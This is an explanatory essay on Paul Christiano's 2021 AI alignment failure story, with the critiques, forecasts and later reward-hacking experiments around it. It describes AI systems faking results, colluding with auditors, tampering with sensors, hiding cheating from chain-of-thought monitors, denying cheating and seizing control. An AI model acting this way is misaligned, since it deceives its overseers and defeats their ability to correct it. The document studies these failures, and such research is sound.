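# Paul Christiano's "Another (outer) alignment failure story" (2021) as a forecast

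## What the story says and what kind of forecast it is

*Another (outer) alignment failure story* is a short piece of speculative fiction that the AI researcher Paul Christiano published in April 2021 for readers who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. It describes an economy that people hand over to machine learning and can then no longer understand. People judge their AI systems by results and correct the systems whenever a result turns out to be fake. Over the years this leaves them with systems that are very good at producing results nobody will ever find fault with, though nobody builds a malicious machine or makes an especially stupid decision. At the end the machines seize the cameras, the data centres and everything else people could have used to learn that something was wrong.

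From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI, where he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's ratings of its output. He founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and advised the US government on testing AI models. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, appointed him to its board.

### The terms

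The AI systems in the story learn by trial and error against a score called the *reward*. Training strengthens behaviour that earns a high reward and weakens the rest. Nobody can compute how safe a city is and feed that into training, so the reward has to come from a *proxy*, something measurable that stands in for the real goal. Reported crime is a proxy for crime, and a bank balance is a proxy for what a person can do with money.

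In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), Christiano defined an AI system as aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. This property, *intent alignment*, concerns the system's motives, not its ability. For example, an assistant that buys apples because it wrongly believes its operator likes them is aligned. An adviser is misaligned if it can predict that an action will infuriate its client but takes it anyway because the client won't find out for months.

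Christiano admitted that the definition is very imprecise, partly because it isn't clear what "trying" means for a machine. A system doesn't necessarily pursue the goal it was trained on. Evolution, for example, selected humans for reproductive fitness, but humans don't try to maximise it. A system can therefore be misaligned in two ways. It may pursue the goal that training rewarded when that goal is not what people wanted (an *outer alignment failure*), or it may pick up some other goal during training (an *inner alignment failure*). The title includes "(outer)" because every machine in the story pursues a natural extension of its training goal. Christiano said he considered this one of the least realistic parts of the story.

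### The 2019 essay

Christiano had already argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that an AI catastrophe would probably not consist of one powerful, malicious system taking its makers by surprise, and he described two other ways it might happen.

In the essay's first part, people get what they can measure. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try a thousand messages and keep the ones that work, and machine learning is very good at that. Trial and error doesn't show how to help Bob figure out whether a vote for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick measurement separates success from failure. Machine learning therefore widens the existing gap between how well people can pursue goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't, and institutions that already favour what they can count will favour it more. Police forces that aim at fewer complaints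 end up suppressing complaints. Investors own more and more on paper, while their advisers manipulate them into thinking their money has changed something.

People notice problems with the proxies and patch them, which works for a while. Then the patching becomes too complicated for people to reason about, so it too has to be done by trial and error, against some other measurable target. Christiano expected that there might be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, which he called "going out with a whimper".

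The essay's other part, "going out with a bang", is about systems that seek influence. Training searches through a huge number of possible policies and keeps those that score well. A policy that aims at influence would score well, because a system has to score well before it is trusted with anything. Tests for good behaviour then favour whatever looks well behaved. The influence-seeking systems stay useful until a war or a serious cyberattack makes recovery impossible, and then many fail together.

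The 2021 story has the same cause as the whimper scenario, but its ending is nearly as violent as that of the bang scenario. Christiano called it only the latest in a series of gradually improving stories that others in the field had helped shape. He had written it some months earlier and published it after a similar post by the researcher Andrew Critch reminded him to.

### The plot

The story opens with a boom in which machine learning runs factories, warehouses, shipping and construction. It also writes code, designs drones and new machine learning systems, and invests money based on audits that other AI systems wrote. Investors can't tell whether they are in a bubble, but the solar farms are real and everybody wants a share. People still roughly follow what is happening. The American defence establishment has no idea what the next war would look like, and mainly wants the boom to go as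 fast at home as in China.

Later in the story, engineers can no longer explain why one robot design beats another, and the case for an investment rests on strange forecasts about the economy six months ahead. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano gave some reasons to expect this loss of understanding. AI systems will have processed far more data about their own domain than any human has, they are fast and numerous, and AI will probably also do the work of understanding a domain well enough to put AI into it. In the story, people therefore rely on results: companies pay their shareholders, the cities survive the war games, and the numbers in the accounts go up.

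Three accidents follow. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, a fund that pays old investors with new investors' money. The client finds out when they try to withdraw. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output and reports an excellent quarter despite having no revenue. In a war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city as long as the enemy also corrupts communications from the city so that everything looks fine from a distance.

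These are *warning shots*, limited accidents that reveal a danger while people can still correct it, and people do. If a fraud comes to light, even much later, the system behind it gets a large negative reward. If somebody revises an audit, the revised figure counts and the system is also penalized. Satellites now watch the city as well. The systems learn to treat this month's bank balance as an early hint of how people will judge the outcome once all the later reports and corrections are in. This *judgement in hindsight* is a far better target than a bank balance, but it is still a proxy.

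People then add *sensors*, meaning any source of information about what is happening, such as a camera, an audit, or a log of somebody's email. They also audit the auditors. The office camera will record anyone who threatens an auditor, and a hundred other cameras will record anyone who tampers with that camera's link. Meanwhile the world gets stranger. Factories mostly make parts for other factories. Academics have given up contributing and instead study the machines that AI designs. Chief executives decide what to delegate, and they sound as if they understand the work because AI assistants write their talking points.

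Many people find this frightening, and at this point they could still stop. They could scrap the new factories, or leave them idle while experts worked out what was going on. But a country that stops alone resigns itself to military irrelevance, and its AI systems can produce a good forecast of what would happen if it stopped and China didn't. Life is also getting better, with beautiful new homes and great products, and it isn't obvious what the harm is.

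Drones cause the next crisis. Once a drone can do damage that nobody can attribute to a legal person, every city needs automated defences, or drones will come to steal, kidnap and extort. It never gets quite that bad, because people see the problem coming and try very hard to fix it. Their solution is a regime of extra cameras, complicated bookkeeping and inventories of everyone who could build a lethal drone. AI systems build and maintain the regime, and no human understands it, but people know that if a drone attacks their city, someone will be held responsible for the damage. In effect, every AI system in the world now loses reward for any harm that the regime can trace back to it. States also sign treaties whose effects nobody can explain, though people can see that nobody is dying. None of this makes the United States much less competitive, because people can measure competitiveness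 and prefer proposals that preserve it.

People train AI systems called *watchdogs* to warn them of hidden dangers. For a time the watchdogs can explain why a particular development is worrying, and people act on the warnings. Later nobody can tell a real scary story from a bogus one. A system trained to find scary stories will always find some, and the public grows numb. Investigating doesn't help, because ordinary AI auditors report no problem and more sceptical ones always report a problem that they can't demonstrate in terms a human would follow. People who take a factory apart find masses of robots and components, and can trace a part along the supply chain without learning what it is for. To find out whether the factory makes widgets or weapons, they have to ask another AI system, which was rewarded in training for making sure that nothing ever causes trouble.

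In the story, the systems prevent any catastrophe that would show up on camera, because the forecasts would include it. The catastrophe that does happen leaves no trace on any report. Machines plant vulnerabilities in the sensors, disrupt communications, and physically destroy cameras too fast for anyone to notice. They seize data centres and replace the training data with images of perfect news. They stop or kill the humans who try to intervene, and everything is then ideal by the standard used to train the machines.

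Christiano told readers that he pictured the machines competing all the time, as two burger chains' marketing systems would. They don't need to conspire to delude humans, because an outcome in which humans are deluded scores well for many of them at once.

The experts in the story are not surprised, because they never had a way to build better sensors fast enough. Automated work on sensors could only optimise what people already knew how to measure. New ideas about where else to look had to come from people thinking ahead or recognising a real warning among the fakes, and by the end that was far too slow.

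### Why better audits leave an incentive to cheat

The story assumes roughly the training scheme that Christiano calls the "unaligned benchmark", which he considers powerful and unsafe. He calls it a benchmark because a safe design has to be about as useful, or competition will push people back to the unsafe one.

The scheme has three components that learn in parallel. A world model predicts what the system will observe after a given series of actions. A reward model learns to predict the ratings people give when they look at a series of actions together with the predicted observations. The third component chooses actions, roughly as DeepMind's AlphaZero chose moves in board games. It searches ahead through possible actions, keeps the best it finds, and learns to propose such actions directly next time. With very strong networks, the system searches through long plans for the ones whose visible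 consequences people would rate highly.

If people can follow a plan step by step, they can penalize any step that interferes with a sensor. If they can't, they have to judge the plan by its predicted observations alone. A machine can make those look good by improving the world or by controlling what reaches the sensors. Christiano expects controlling the sensors to be much easier, because a video feed is subject to far fewer constraints than the world it shows. Making sensors report a good outcome without bringing it about is *measurement tampering*. It is an extreme case of *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Christiano also considered asking people to score plans on whether humans stay in control. He thought this would fail for the same reason, since people can at best tell whether they *seem* to be in control.

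But doesn't the penalty for discovered fraud take care of this? Some made-up numbers help here (they are an illustration, and not Christiano's). An AI adviser can run an honest fund, for a reward of 6. Or it can run a concealed fraud, for a reward of 20 if nobody discovers it and minus 100 if somebody does. If the chance of discovery is *p*, the fraud has an expected reward of

20(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 20 − 120*p*

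and this is more than 6 whenever *p* is below 14/120, about 12%.

Suppose ordinary frauds start out with a 5% chance of discovery. Their expected reward is 14, so the adviser commits them. Better audits raise the chance to 50%, the expected reward falls to minus 40, and the adviser stops. But suppose another scheme involves corrupting the auditor and has a 2% chance of discovery, which the better audits don't change. Its expected reward is 17.6, nearly three times that of the honest fund, so the adviser still has an incentive to commit it. A heavier penalty lowers the chance of discovery below which fraud has a higher expected reward than honesty, but doesn't eliminate the problem. With a penalty of minus 1,000, that threshold is about 1.4%, so a fraud with a 1% chance of discovery still beats honesty. Worse, an undiscovered fraud is recorded in the training data as a success worth 20, so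 training reinforces it.

All this assumes a system that estimates *p* well and selects purely for expected reward. A system that had come to avoid fraud as such would run the honest fund at any value of *p*. The plot therefore depends on whether punishing the cheating that people discover makes a system honest or makes it careful to avoid discovery, which can't be settled with algebra.

### Conditions and timing

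Christiano's story differs from what he expected to happen in three ways: alignment is somewhat harder, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. He put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each. One reader remarked that a competent society and a terrible outcome were an odd pairing. Christiano replied that he expected people to have what would feel to them like a long time to work on the problem, and to get much further than they do in the story.

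The product of the three figures, between 0.1% and 0.8%, means very little. Each percentile gives the chance of a case at least that extreme on one axis, and many different histories would qualify. Multiplying also requires the axes to be independent, and they aren't, because how badly things go depends on how hard alignment is and how well society copes. If the three moved together perfectly, the chance of landing this far out on all of them would be 10% to 20%, which is 25 to 100 times the product. If competence mostly prevents bad outcomes, the chance could be below the product. The calculation also leaves out similar stories, such as one where a less competent society reaches the same ending sooner.

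Christiano also gave a similar-looking but unrelated number on the podcast AXRP (2021) that December, when he guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. Unlike the percentiles, that figure measures expected loss, and it already accounts for the chance that alignment succeeds. As for any one storyline, he had written in the 2019 essay that a "precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely".

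The story has no dates. It centres on a *takeoff* of about three years, the period in which AI goes from noticeably changing the world to far exceeding human abilities. Christiano's own guess was 3 to 30 years, depending largely on when one starts counting, so three felt a bit fast to him. He thought the story would be much scarier with a much faster takeoff and a good deal less scary with a much slower one, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems.

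His expectations have since moved towards the fast end. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He thought six months of fully automated AI research could bring more algorithmic progress than most of the previous decade. Two months later, in the interview *Paul Christiano*, he told Patel (2026) that without a slowdown there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, AI much better than humans at almost everything, within a year. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%.

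These estimates cover every route to losing control, so, like the percentiles, they don't give a probability for the 2021 story. If anything, they count against the details of its setting. Christiano had noted in 2019 that with a fast enough takeoff, the same basic problems would play out inside an AI lab rather than across the world. In that case, there may be no time for the story's strange factories, treaties or drone regime.

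At the end of the story, Christiano suggested varying several things, including speed and how the machines generalise from their training. A system might come to care only about the score its own copy receives, in which case it would need to seize only the hardware it runs on, not every sensor at once. Or it might have an unrelated goal and behave well in training to gain power for later. It could then leave the cameras alone and make sure that nobody can take its resources back. Christiano expected both kinds of system to fail earlier than the machines in the story. He thought there would be more technical ways to avoid these failures, but that extra sensors would help much less. He added that some researchers, including some at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would find the version he told wildly implausible for that reason.

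He also doubted that society would be this competent and unified. There is probably a family of stories in which everything is a mess much earlier, with AI systems openly stealing and committing fraud while the mechanisms for correcting them collapse. A huge amount of alignment research would be going on in the background, much of it with powerful AI assistance, and the story requires that it not succeed in time. The story also requires AI to handle long-range plans well enough that nobody can compete without it. The systems' exact inner workings matter less, and Christiano thought the plot would still work if they relied much more on explicit planning or hardly learned at all.

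### What would count for or against it

The story gives no date or overall probability, so nobody can score it like a weather forecast. Evidence can still count for or against its conditions, mechanism and order of events, though some parts are much easier to test than others.

In the story's late stages, people are healthy, rich and safe by every measure they have. A world in which AI systems really did serve people would look the same by those measures, so a long boom without disasters is weak evidence against the story's ending. The early stages are easier to check, because frauds come to light, people impose penalties, and observers can see what the systems do next.

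Evidence for the story would include people judging AI work by its results because they can no longer follow how it was produced, competition making it hard to stop and check, and systems faking the measures used to judge them. The strongest evidence would be systems that respond to punishment by cheating less visibly. The order of events also matters. In the story, small accidents lead to real repairs, and warnings work for years before they stop working.

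The story would be a less plausible forecast if penalties made systems honest even where nobody can check, or if people learned to understand AI plans about as fast as the plans grew more complicated, since watchdogs would then stay useful. An agreement between the United States and China to slow down would remove the pressure to keep deploying AI. Some other disaster might also come first, such as an open grab for power by a system with its own goal, or widespread fraud and chaos. That would support much of Christiano's worry but count against this particular story, in which nothing alarming appears on camera, even at the end.

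## Objections to the argument and expert judgements of it

### Competition or misalignment

Most of the story's first critics shared Christiano's worry about AI. They thought he had identified the wrong cause of failure, or that something else would go wrong first.

Critch blamed competition in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (March 2021), which tells a story called the "Production Web". Tech companies sell software that can do a manager's job, and firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms begin trading with each other, faster than regulators can follow. They sell people abundant goods at very low prices, which makes it hard to prove in court that they do any harm. By the time everyone agrees that the firms are dangerous, their factories are too well defended to shut down. Production then gradually uses up the farmland,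 the drinking water and the oxygen.

Critch retold the story twice, once with engineers losing their jobs before managers and once with banks that automate to keep up, and the ending stayed the same. He called this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out the steps. For example, a group walking to a restaurant will get there even if someone wanders off for a minute. In the story, the process is competitive pressure to produce. Aligning individual companies' AI may not stop it, so Critch also wanted research on how to make competition milder and cooperation easier.

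Christiano replied by asking which machine in Critch's Production Web story makes the bad decision. He asked why an automated chief executive that wanted what its shareholders want wouldn't tell the board where things were heading, or work as hard on securing oxygen as electricity when oxygen ran short. He thought an aligned firm could automate, trade and save as aggressively as its rivals and still spend the proceeds on people, with very little loss of efficiency. He concluded that the machines in the story must be misaligned.

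Every machine in Christiano's story is misaligned. For example, the system that writes reports for a Ponzi scheme considers many reports and picks one that will deflect the auditor, though it can predict that the client would object. None of the machines tries to help people and fails because of what the others do.

Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees. In his example, a company's board at first meets regularly with its automated chief executive to correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board drops them, knowing that the company will drift further from what the board wants. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they can't agree to stop. Critch also warned against treating nearly perfect alignment as perfect, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. That arithmetic applies only if errors compound uncorrected,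 and whether they would is a large part of what he and Christiano disagreed about.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who reviewed both stories for a newsletter, thought each was plausible because it contained both failures, and that neither would be very plausible if people fixed either one. This fits Christiano's plot, where misalignment explains why the adviser commits fraud and competition explains why people keep using such advisers. The dispute therefore matters much less for the forecast than for deciding what to research. Christiano accepted that AI negotiators might help broker an international agreement to stop. He wasn't focused on that, but thought it might be the easiest way to avoid the ending.

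### War, informers and propaganda

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, asked why the story contains war games but no war. He argued that wars have been common in history and that rapid technological change should tempt someone to start one. Christiano replied that he was mostly extrapolating from the last seventy years, that the takeoff is much shorter than that, and that a hot war might come before it. This is a fair answer, but the story still assumes peace without explaining it.

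Kokotajlo also expected some people to build AI systems that don't try to look good to humans, perhaps because those people think machines should replace us. Christiano imagined that such systems exist in the story too, but add only a little competitive pressure, because cameras and the occasional expensive audit don't slow everyone else down much.

A harder question in the same discussion was why no inspector AI informs on the others, since exposing the plan to seize the world's cameras should earn it an enormous reward.

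Christiano replied that people wouldn't be able to follow the demonstration. The plan must be one that wouldn't look clearly bad to them even after somebody had pointed out every catch in it. It might rely on tiny machines that behave in complicated ways, or on interactions between computer systems that no human can work out and that would take far too much computation to simulate. It might involve building new AI systems whose behaviour people can judge only from predictions. If people could follow the demonstration, they would hardly need informers, because they would already have trained systems to explain such risks.

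Christiano called how hard events become to follow one of the big ways in which the story was more pessimistic than he was. He expected events to become that hard to follow eventually, but thought it more likely that AI would first have had time to solve alignment or help people reorganise the world.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI and philosophy, expected other trouble before the failure in the story, and asked what would stop nations, parties and individuals from driving each other mad with AI propaganda. Christiano replied that the systems in the story are aligned enough to protect people from it. He said that automated systems read most messages first and show the recipient what each is meant to achieve. He argued that an attacker who generates a thousand messages and sends the most manipulative one must be able to identify it, so an equally capable defender can too.

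Dai then described a subtler attack, an apparently normal conversation about right and wrong that steers someone towards a chosen conclusion. The person and their AI may both be unable to find the error, since nobody has a reliable method for checking philosophical arguments. Christiano mostly set this aside, because his story covers a short period of calendar time and he hoped people would put off the deep moral questions until after it. He conceded that the whole problem of manipulation might be too hard for civilization to cope with, though he didn't think it was especially hard in principle.

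These replies are hard to reconcile. The answer about informers works only if people can't understand a danger even when an AI points it out, while the answer about propaganda works only if AI warnings are effective. Both could be true, since it is easier to explain what a message is meant to do to its reader than what a million factories are doing. But then the story requires AI systems to remain useful advisers on small matters while becoming useless as advisers on the main danger.

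Dai also asked why researchers don't use AI to improve alignment, for example by having AI advisers criticise each other's proposals. Christiano replied that the people in the story do train their systems by such methods or better ones, and that it was unclear whether any of these would change the main course of events. This reply is weak because it only restates the assumption that alignment research fails. He gave more of a reason in 2026, when he wrote that AI work on strategy and concepts may remain "slop", optimised for short-term performance. Humans would still have to sort the good ideas from the merely plausible ones, so this answer, too, partly depends on what people can understand, unlike the answers about war and about Critch's firms.

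### The diamond in the vault

In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center published a technical version of the story's sensor problem, which it called *eliciting latent knowledge*. In its main example, an AI operates the locks and other machinery of a vault that holds a diamond. Part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after any series of actions. People approve actions if the forecast video shows the diamond still in place.

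Some actions keep the thief out, while others let the thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera, and the video looks the same either way. But the predictor probably had to model what the thief would do in order to forecast that video, so its computation may contain information that amounts to "the diamond is gone". The problem is to train another part, the reporter, to read that information and truthfully answer "Is the diamond still there?"

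The obvious method is to train the reporter on cases in which people know the answer. Unfortunately, two very different reporters would get all of those cases right:

- One translates what the predictor has worked out about the diamond.
- The other works out what a person watching the video would believe, and reports that.

The honest and dishonest reporters give different answers only when the video fools people, and people can't supply correct answers for those cases. The centre looked for ways to favour the honest reporter, such as preferring simpler or faster reporters, but for each method it could describe a situation in which the method would still favour the dishonest one. A prize contest the following year drew 197 proposals, none of which was a full solution.

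A solution to this problem would break the plot of the 2021 story at the point where people take the factory apart. They could ask whether the machinery makes weapons and believe the answer without understanding how it works. The informers would also become useful, because people could check accusations they couldn't follow. The story therefore assumes that this problem, or one very like it, remains unsolved while AI takes over the economy.

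### Seven ways to lose control

In September 2021 the researchers Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin compared seven scenarios in which AI systems take over. They sorted the scenarios by whether AI abilities jump suddenly, whether one or many systems take over, and what the systems are trying to do.

| Scenario | Sudden jump? | Who takes over | What the systems pursue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Yes | One system | A badly chosen training goal, or an unrelated one |
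| Flash economy (Critch) | Yes, over months | Many | Production and trade |
| *What failure looks like*, part one | No | Many | Measurable proxies, such as reported crime |
| The 2021 story | No | Many | Outcomes that look good to people |
| Production Web (Critch) | No | Many | Production |
| *What failure looks like*, part two | No | Many | Unrelated goals picked up in training |
| Soft takeoff (Kokotajlo) | No | One that pulls ahead | Either kind of goal |

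Clarke and Martin described the training goal as a window, made up of human ratings and statistics, through which a system sees the world. They took the window in the first part of the 2019 essay to be large and detailed, so that even very powerful machines would find it hard to do something terrible without it showing, and there is perhaps an even chance that they leave some humans alone. In the 2021 story the window is smaller and easier to manipulate, so people lose control sooner and are much less likely to survive.

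This is also why they expected more and worse warning shots in the 2021 story. With a smaller window, more kinds of misbehaviour look fine at first, so a machine will try more of them, and some will be discovered later. The factory that colludes with its auditors is one example.

Clarke and Martin first argued that competition must be somewhat stronger than in the 2019 version, or progress faster, to explain why people don't stop after all these accidents. In a follow-up, Martin, with Clarke's help, argued that competition must be weaker, because people put so much coordinated effort into repairs. Christiano's plot fits the first reading better, because the people in it make many repairs but strongly prefer the ones that don't make them less competitive.

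There might also be no accidents. The auditor and the factory collude only if they are too short-sighted to see that somebody will eventually find out. If AI systems planned far ahead from the start, both would see this and wait until they were strong enough to get away with something bigger. Nearly every system might then start deceiving people soon after it was deployed.

Even many accidents might not help, because small disasters could wreck institutions and trust that people would need later. The follow-up also compared two precedents for how people respond to warnings. Governments have fought wars without using nuclear weapons that might have given them an advantage, which suggests that people can refrain from using something terrible. With climate change, the first calculations date from 1896 and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, yet emissions continued because burning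 fuel was so useful and the harm was slow and spread across everyone. Climate change looks like the closer match, because the AI systems in the story are extremely useful and the harm they do is hard to see.

Clarke had also surveyed other experts with Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett. In 2021 they wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The survey asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, one that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, and to estimate how likely each of several causes was. On average, they assigned a probability of 18% to part one of the 2019 essay, 16% to part two and 16% to a single system that suddenly becomes superintelligent. War and misuse together received 26%, and everything else 25%.

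The 2021 story was not an option in the survey. A respondent who believed in something like it might have chosen part one because the cause is similar, part two because it is also violent, or "other". Clarke and Martin estimated that their seven scenarios together covered 50% to 75% of the probability, most likely nearer to 50%. The survey's three scenarios account for about half, which leaves at most 25 percentage points, and probably far fewer, for the other four.

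These figures also assume that a catastrophe occurs. If the chance of one were 20%, a scenario with an 18% share would have a probability of less than 4%. The respondents had chosen to work on AI risk, so their answers show which dangers the field took seriously in 2021 but are weak evidence of how likely those dangers were.

### How Christiano's own view changed

By December 2021, when he spoke to AXRP, Christiano's usual picture of failure was less violent than the one he had published in April. He compared AI systems to employees who care only about their performance reviews. Such an employee can do a lot of good work, but will fake some numbers if the review is at the end of the week and the fraud won't be discovered until the week after. So the boss extends the review period to a month, and later to several years. Each extension fixes every problem seen so far. The remaining problems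 are always slower or more elaborate than any the boss has seen, which makes it hard to get anyone to act on them.

In the worst case, the systems work out that they could take over the reviews and give themselves perfect scores forever. Christiano said it was really unclear whether this could happen. He expected that, by default, people would drift, like someone who is very rich on paper but whose instructions somehow never lead to anything. He thought there would be violence if people pushed back hard, but he didn't think they would.

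He was very unsure how soon AI would transform the economy. He gave a 5% to 10% chance that AI would be doing most things much faster than humans and taking over most jobs within ten years, about 25% within twenty years, and about 50% within forty. He thought it implausible that an AI would race far ahead inside a laboratory before it had much effect on the world, because AI researchers no better than human ones would at first improve AI only about as fast as humans did.

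In the February 2023 talk, Christiano still considered a world full of AI systems the most likely setting for a catastrophe, and put the probability of the outcomes he described in the tens of percent. He now discussed two reasons for a takeover together, reward hacking and *deceptive alignment*, in which a system has some unrelated goal and behaves well in training so that nobody changes it. He didn't know whether a penalty for breaking a server would teach a system to leave servers alone or to make sure that nobody ever marked its behaviour as bad. He thought that if the problem was real, there was a very good chance that laboratory experiments would show it in advance.

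Christiano also gave a better answer to the question about informers in the talk. He compared the machines to people deciding whether to join a coup. While humans are in control, each machine behaves because the others would stop it or report it. Once a joint takeover could succeed, each has reason to join if it expects the rest to. A war, or a few misbehaving systems, could lead them all to join. This explanation works even if people could have understood every warning, since there may be none until it is too late. But it makes the takeover more sudden, and more like part two of the 2019 essay.

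That April Christiano published a set of probabilities. He put the probability of AI takeover at 22%, with 15 points from systems that humans build and 7 from systems that those systems build later. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of AI that makes human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future by then. He warned that his numbers changed from day to day.

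In summer 2026 Christiano returned to the Alignment Research Center as executive director. In explaining why, he put the chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman at 20% to 30%, meaning that nobody could use them to get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. His overall probability of a takeover was similar, but he called that a bit of a coincidence, because existing methods might be good enough in principle but developers might apply them badly, or the methods might fail and somebody might find a replacement in time.

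One critic found it odd to speak of methods continuing to work when Christiano himself says today's models aren't aligned with what people intend. The critic also thought that most of what companies call alignment is ordinary training for useful behaviour and has no real chance of working on much more capable systems. Christiano agreed that his 70% to 80% included methods as crude as adjusting the training tasks. According to Patel, who interviewed him that November, Christiano thinks no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of letting people control superintelligence.

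His overall estimate has hardly changed since 2023, but he expects the danger much sooner. He puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three if there is no slowdown. He now takes seriously the rapid laboratory takeoff that he found implausible in 2021.

Christiano has also changed his mind about which goals AI systems are likely to have. In the 2021 story, they pursue outcomes that people will approve of in hindsight. In 2026 he was more worried about systems that seek reward for its own sake, and about *scheming*, where a system with ambitious goals of its own appears aligned so that people will deploy it widely. He wrote that current models are obsessively focused on the task in front of them and would take over only if that helped with the task. He feared that training might make them drift into long-term goals, and that every test would then reward the drift. In his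 statement on joining OpenAI's board, he said recent incidents had shown that the danger from training for reward is more than theoretical.

Christiano still holds the core of the 2021 argument, and in one respect he has become more confident of it. He wrote that the evidence of the last few years had made it look more likely that penalties produce systems that still seek reward and simply try harder not to get caught. He also repeated his worry that people may be unable to tell an AI assistant that has found a real threat from one that is raising a false alarm.

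The centre is now trying to get around this by explaining how a neural network produces its behaviour. With such an explanation, people might be able to predict that a model will tell the truth only while it believes it is in training. Christiano gave the most ambitious version about a 10% chance of succeeding in time.

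## Experiments on AI systems that game their measures

Several of the story's claims are about how trained systems behave, so researchers can test them without waiting for an economy to change. For the story to hold, approval training must produce systems that are good at looking right, penalties must make cheating less visible without ending it, extra sensors must work for a while, and the machines must keep pursuing the goal that training rewarded. The last of these claims has held up worst in experiments.

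### Learning to look right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how approval training affects human judges. They took two language models of about seven billion parameters each, tiny by today's standards, and trained both with reinforcement learning from human feedback. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. The question-answering model's reward came from a model that imitated human ratings. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests available, because in a trial run, people checking a program typically wrote two or three simple tests.

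Afterwards 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program. They earned more for correct verdicts. Training had barely changed how often the models were right, but people now approved their work more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points. They also accepted far more of the wrong answers:

| Task | Source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
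|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Ratings of arguments about such questions | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | General ratings of chatbots by the public | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | The two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The question-answering model had learned to argue more consistently and invent more convincing evidence. The wrong programs had become harder to read, so the students relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they weren't getting lazy. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, the models improved and misled people far less often, so the proxy had probably caused the problem.

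This is good evidence for the early part of the story. It is weaker evidence for the later part, because people with unlimited time had already worked out the right answers, so a better measure existed and its only drawback was the time it took.

The experiment also doesn't show that the models knew they were wrong, as the financial adviser in the story does. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. A similar detector had been nearly perfect at catching a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but theirs did about as well as guessing on these models. The detector may have missed what the models knew, or the models may have believed their own wrong answers.

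Later work has moved to models that act on their own. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turned simple grid games into text. Each game has a visible reward and a hidden score for what its designers wanted, and training small models on the visible reward widened the gap between the two. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported how five frontier models behaved on hacking tasks. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), all five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. A false denial is closer to Christiano's story than a convincing mistake is, though a model could also deny cheating because it doesn't classify what it did as cheating.

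### What penalties teach

Many frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer, so people can sometimes read a plan to cheat before the model carries it out. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried using this to stop cheating. They trained a model on programming tasks while a second model read its reasoning, and they took away reward when the reasoning showed an intention to cheat. A little of this pressure helped, but with more of it the model kept cheating at a high rate and stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

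Google got a similar result by accident, according to *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). In a small training run, a penalty meant for shortcuts was also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from the company's safety report. Over the run, signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while cheating-related words in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of cheats the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not cover the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheats about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

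If the number of cheats also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126, then the openly discussed ones fell only from about 89 to 80, while the silent ones rose from about 11 to 46. The problem would have been growing, but anyone counting suspicious words would have thought it had shrunk by more than half.

Developers know about this danger and still run into it. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, reported in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that Anthropic had accidentally exposed the reasoning of its Claude Mythos Preview model to such pressure in about 8% of training episodes. This was at least the second such accident at the company.

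Leaving the reasoning alone may not be enough either. In *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers trained a small model on puzzles and penalized certain words only in its final answer. The penalty could change the reasoning too. Reasoning that looks safe tends to lead to an answer that looks safe, so training can reinforce both. In earlier experiments for Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers. The models learned to do so nearly every time and seldom mentioned the hints, though nobody had penalized them for mentioning anything.

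All these experiments concern what a model writes about its cheating. In the story, people instead punish the fraud itself once they find it, which could in principle teach honesty. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that it often won't. His analysis has the same structure as the adviser's choice between an honest fund and a concealed fraud. He concludes that when breaking a safety rule increases reward, training favours agents that treat the rule as an obstacle rather than a clue to what people want. He adds that an agent might learn to tell alignment training from ordinary work, and respect the rules only during alignment training.

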